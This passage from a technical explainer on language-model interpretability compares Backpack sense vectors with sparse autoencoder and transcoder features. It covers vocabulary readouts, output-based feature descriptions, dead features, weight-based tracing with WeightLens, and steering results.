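The affected words give the senses a little more support. Both edits raised "expense" most. Next, the sense edit raised "burden" and "cost", while the hidden-state edit raised "burden" and "deficit". People had suggested "cost" as a substitute for "charge", but not "burden" or "deficit". One example can't establish a general difference in precision, but the sense vector has a practical advantage. It belongs to the word "charge", so someone can inspect it before running the model on a sentence. The hidden-state edit changed entry 87, which has no connection to any particular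 word.

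## Comparison with sparse features

Cruz and Aji's hidden-state edit for "charge" changed entry 87, and people can rarely tell what a single entry represents. One common explanation, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, is superposition. A network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as nearly perpendicular directions, so each neuron contributes to several features. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover those directions. Each direction they find is a vector with as many entries as a hidden state, so it can be multiplied by the output matrix, as a sense vector can. Many published descriptions of sparse features therefore already include a vocabulary readout.

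### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Researchers run a finished model on a large amount of text, save its hidden states from one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild them. The model itself stays frozen. For a hidden state $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $a$ has one entry per feature, called the feature's activation, and there are many more features than entries in the hidden state. In its basic form, training minimises

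$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The decoder vectors must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could shrink every activation and lengthen the vectors to compensate. Some versions enforce sparsity more directly by keeping only the few largest activations.

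A transcoder has the same two matrices, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation instead of reconstructing a state.

In both designs, each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines what activates the feature, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds when active. The readout of the decoder vector lists the tokens that the feature directly promotes.

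In the toy vocabulary example, the model's last vector for the text about mortgages was (1.1, −0.1). If an autoencoder rebuilds it from one active feature, with activation 1 and decoder vector (1, 0), the result is (1, 0), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1).

| Token | Logit in the model | From the feature | From the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| loan | 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
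| the | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Loan" leads "river" by 2.4 points. The feature accounts for 2 of them, and no feature in the dictionary accounts for the remaining 0.4. The feature isn't specific to "bank", since "mortgage" or "credit" might activate it too.

### Describing a feature by what it promotes

Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what those texts have in common. This describes what activates the feature, but not which words it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on text about business and financial competition but promotes words about war. Together, the texts and the promoted words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

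They compared feature descriptions from three sources. The first was the texts that activate the feature. The second was the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the readout of the feature's decoder vector, which was first passed through the model's final normalisation. For the third, which they call TokenChange, they ran the model on 32 random snippets with the feature held at a high value and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. TokenChange includes the effect of later layers, which the readout skips.

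Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 9,600 autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they held the feature at several strengths while the model containing it continued openings such as "I think". A judge then used the description to pick the right set of continuations out of three, so guessing would score 33%.

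The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed in three of the groups. "Both" means that the language model writing the description was given the activating texts and the readout.

| Features from | Input test: texts | Readout | Both | Output test: texts | Readout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward layers | 56.4 | 20.2 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-2 small, hidden states | 44.4 | 23.7 | 59.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 47.2 |
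| GPT-2 small, feed-forward layers | 39.7 | 6.3 | 51.2 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that activating texts describe a feature's inputs better and that output-based descriptions capture its effects better. The first claim holds in every row of the table. The second holds only for GPT-2's feed-forward features, where the readout leads by about 4 points, and the other two rows are ties within the margin of error. The second claim also holds for Gemma's hidden-state features, where readouts passed the output test 56.5% of the time and activating texts 49.2%. TokenChange, which includes the later layers, beat the readout on Llama's feed-forward features (53.1% against 48.2%) but not on Gemma's hidden states, so including those layers did not help consistently.

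Adding the readout to the activating texts raised the input score by about 6 to 15 points, which is surprising because the readout does so badly on that test when used alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer, more informative description gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word, which may partly explain the gain.

Sparse features are usually inactive, so a wrong description probably gives zero activation on all ten sentences. A tie counts as a failure, which would explain a score as low as 6.3%. Neurons almost always respond a little, so a wrong description of a neuron should pass about half the time. The readout's score of 71.2% for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 85.6% for activating texts, is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the scores in the table.

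The readout's great advantage is that it needs little computation. Describing every feed-forward feature in Gemma-2 2B took about 140 times less computation than collecting activating texts, even from a small sample. But the readout can only describe what tokens can express, so it is a poor guide to features that track, for example, a position in the text. On the output test, it did worse in early layers and improved with depth, as we would expect from a method that skips every later layer.

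Gur-Arieh and colleagues read and compared the two kinds of description for 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. The descriptions matched for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together. For another 23, the readout gave a broader version of the same concept, and for the remaining 13 there was no clear connection.

Avrahamy and colleagues found less favourable results when they described autoencoder features in order to explain neurons. Descriptions based on both the readout and activating texts scored 1 to 5 points higher than descriptions without the readout at predicting what activates the neuron, but 1 to 7 points lower when a judge had to match descriptions to activating texts. The descriptions without the readout came from a public website and were produced by a different procedure, so the readout may not have caused either difference.

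### Features that no text activates

Researchers call a feature dead if it never activates on any text in the sample. In some Gemma autoencoders, up to 29% of features are dead. The method based on activating texts cannot be applied to these features because the sample contains no such texts for them, but a dead feature still has a decoder vector and therefore a readout.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the readout and TokenChange to write prompts for 1,850 dead features. For each feature, they tried 150 sentences and 1,450 strings of listed tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features from hidden states and 9% of those from feed-forward layers. One feature's readout was full of words about games and players, and a line about "player agency" and branching narratives activated it.

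Of the revived features, 73% needed only a beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report how many features the same number of random tokens would have revived, so the unusual prompts may explain the result as much as the word lists do. Still, the result shows that many features called dead can activate, but didn't on the sampled text.

### Reading transcoder features from their weights

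Readouts describe what a feature promotes, but a transcoder's weights can also help to explain what activates it. Suppose a feature in an early layer has activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$, and a later feature has encoder vector $e$. The early feature adds $a\,d$ to the running vector, so its direct contribution to the later feature is

$$a \times (d \cdot e)$$

The dot product is fixed, and the text affects only $a$. A Backpack splits its logits in the same way, into a sense weight and a fixed score. But this formula is only approximate, unlike the Backpack's, because it skips the attention and normalisation between the two layers.

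WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), builds on this split. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix to list tokens that might activate the feature, and keeps only those with extreme scores. It also looks for earlier features with an unusually strong fixed connection to this one and adds their tokens as candidates. Then it runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards any that do not activate the feature. Users can also add the top tokens from the decoder's readout, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat these as optional because they may be noisy and WeightLens cannot check them.

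The check on input tokens is necessary because a correctly calculated projection can still be misleading about what activates a feature. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on forms of "all", but the tokens that best match its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its strongest fixed connection is to a feature in layer 18, whose own list includes "All", "all" and "ALL".

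WeightLens produced descriptions that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the other features depend on context, so no single token is enough to activate them. In Gemma and Llama, readable features are least common in the middle layers. Some readable features in later layers link a word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for".

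In tests on about 250 features per layer, WeightLens descriptions matched or beat descriptions based on activating texts at identifying inputs that activate a feature. The text-based descriptions were better at covering everything a feature responds to. WeightLens misses some of this because it drops words that don't activate the feature without context. For a feature that responds to Python plotting code and also to the word "receptor", it kept "receptor" but dropped "plots" and "plotted", even though both are strongly connected to the feature.

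Neither kind of description predicted a feature's effect on generated text well. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A transcoder feature contributes to only one layer's update, and other parts of the model can supply much the same information.

### Steering with sparse features

If a feature stands for a concept, raising its activation should make the model write about that concept. *AxBench* (2025) compared this kind of steering with other methods and found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

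Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and steering with those features came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. Even when they used only the parts of the procedure for interpreting features, the chosen features had a surprisingly strong effect on the concepts in their labels. They also found that features need not be very sparse to be useful for steering.

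The two findings are compatible. An autoencoder can contain good directions for steering that people miss because they choose features by the wrong labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests suggest a reason: a label based on activating texts may describe a feature's inputs well but its effect badly. However, a supervised procedure needs examples of the concept, and much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they find concepts without any. The rebuttal mainly shows that the autoencoder's features are better than *AxBench* suggested. It gives less support to the idea that people can pick the useful features just by interpreting them.

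### Two kinds of dictionary

A sense vector can't have quite the same mismatch between inputs and effects. Because of how a Backpack divides up its dictionary, a sense vector's input is always the token it belongs to, and its readout is its effect, apart from the weight.

| | Senses in the original Backpack | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| What each vector belongs to | One token | Any text that activates it |
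| When the vectors are learned | Together with the model | Afterwards, from a frozen model |
| What the sum leaves out | Nothing | The reconstruction error |
| What the readout leaves out | The sense weight | The activation and all later layers |
| Vectors in use | 16 for every token so far | Often fewer than 100 per position and layer |

(The last figure comes from Gemma's transcoders, which have 70 to 88 active features per position in the first eight layers and 13 to 41 in the last eight.)

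The fact that each sense vector belongs to one word matters most for edits. Someone can change what "MacBook" predicts by editing its sense vectors, without changing those of any other word. Changing how a model writes about art is harder because the relevant senses are scattered over thousands of words. Hewitt and colleagues strengthened 40% of all senses to steer towards a topic, whereas a single sparse feature might cover much of that topic.

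Learning the vectors along with the model removes the reconstruction error and makes the vectors part of the prediction. Gao and colleagues count a design as interpretable from the start, rather than through a tool applied later, if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that a change to them directly changes what the model predicts. In a Backpack, the senses are the only route to the output. An autoencoder is separate from the model, which would make the same predictions without it. Anyone can therefore fit an autoencoder to a capable model without making the model worse, while a Backpack has to be trained from scratch, and its per-token dictionary requires either less depth or more parameters.

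Direct projection skips more layers for earlier features. A feature fitted to the last hidden state has only the final normalisation between it and the output matrix. A feature from layer 4 still has to pass through most of the network, so Cui and colleagues' objection to direct projection applies to it in full. Sign is less of a problem because ReLU activations can't be negative, so a feature's direct effect never reverses its word list, just as in the original Backpack.

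Features can also stand for things that no word names. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe one in layer 12 of Gemma that activates when the text refers back to something definite or already mentioned, with cues such as "this", "the former" and "the latter". A Backpack's Transformer may well compute the same property, but it would show up only in the sense weights, not in any sense vector. The feature gives the property a location and an activation that we can measure. Its readout probably wouldn't help us name it, because "already mentioned" is not a preference for particular tokens. (They identified it by tracing which earlier tokens contributed to its activation.)

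Both dictionaries leave much of the effect of context unexplained. WeightLens traces some activations to single tokens, but there is no equivalent tool for a Backpack's weights.

No published test seems to compare sense vectors with sparse features on the same task. Avrahamy and colleagues compare vocabulary channels with autoencoder features, but their channels come from neurons, not from a Backpack. One fair test would be to fit an autoencoder to a Backpack's weighted sum, just before the output matrix. The readouts of its features would then be exact, like those of the sense vectors, apart from the reconstruction error. Researchers could remove a gendered feature in one run and sense 10 of the profession noun in another, adjust both edits until they reduced bias equally, and compare the side effects.

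### A shared dictionary with an exact readout

A model could also combine the two designs by learning a shared dictionary during training and placing it directly before the output matrix $W$. With dictionary vectors $d_k$ and activations $a_k$ computed from the whole text, the logits would be

$$z = W \sum_k a_k\, d_k = \sum_k a_k\, (W d_k)$$

Each readout $W d_k$ would be exact up to its activation, as in a Backpack, and many words could use the same vector, as in an autoencoder. The model would predict from the sum itself, so there would be no reconstruction error.

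Gao and colleagues describe a related design from 2024, Codebook Features, which replaces hidden states with sparse combinations of vectors from a learned codebook. Training combines next-token prediction with a reconstruction loss. The published results cover fairly small models and few tasks. When more layers follow a codebook, readouts of its vectors have the same gap as readouts of any other feature.

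A shared dictionary would not necessarily use fewer parameters. With 32,000 vectors of 768 numbers each, it would need about 25 million parameters, and a matrix to compute the activations would need as many again. The total is close to the 46 million that the Small Backpack added to its Transformer. With 8,000 vectors, the total would fall to about 12 million, if that many vectors were enough to predict well.

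The arbitrary-basis problem would also become more serious, because a dictionary with many more vectors than dimensions can produce almost any output. A strict limit on how many vectors can be active would restrict the possible outputs, since 20 at a time can't reach every point in a 768-dimensional space, but it would probably also make predictions worse. And because the vectors would no longer belong to words, nobody could look up what "bank" contributes before the model had read a text containing it.
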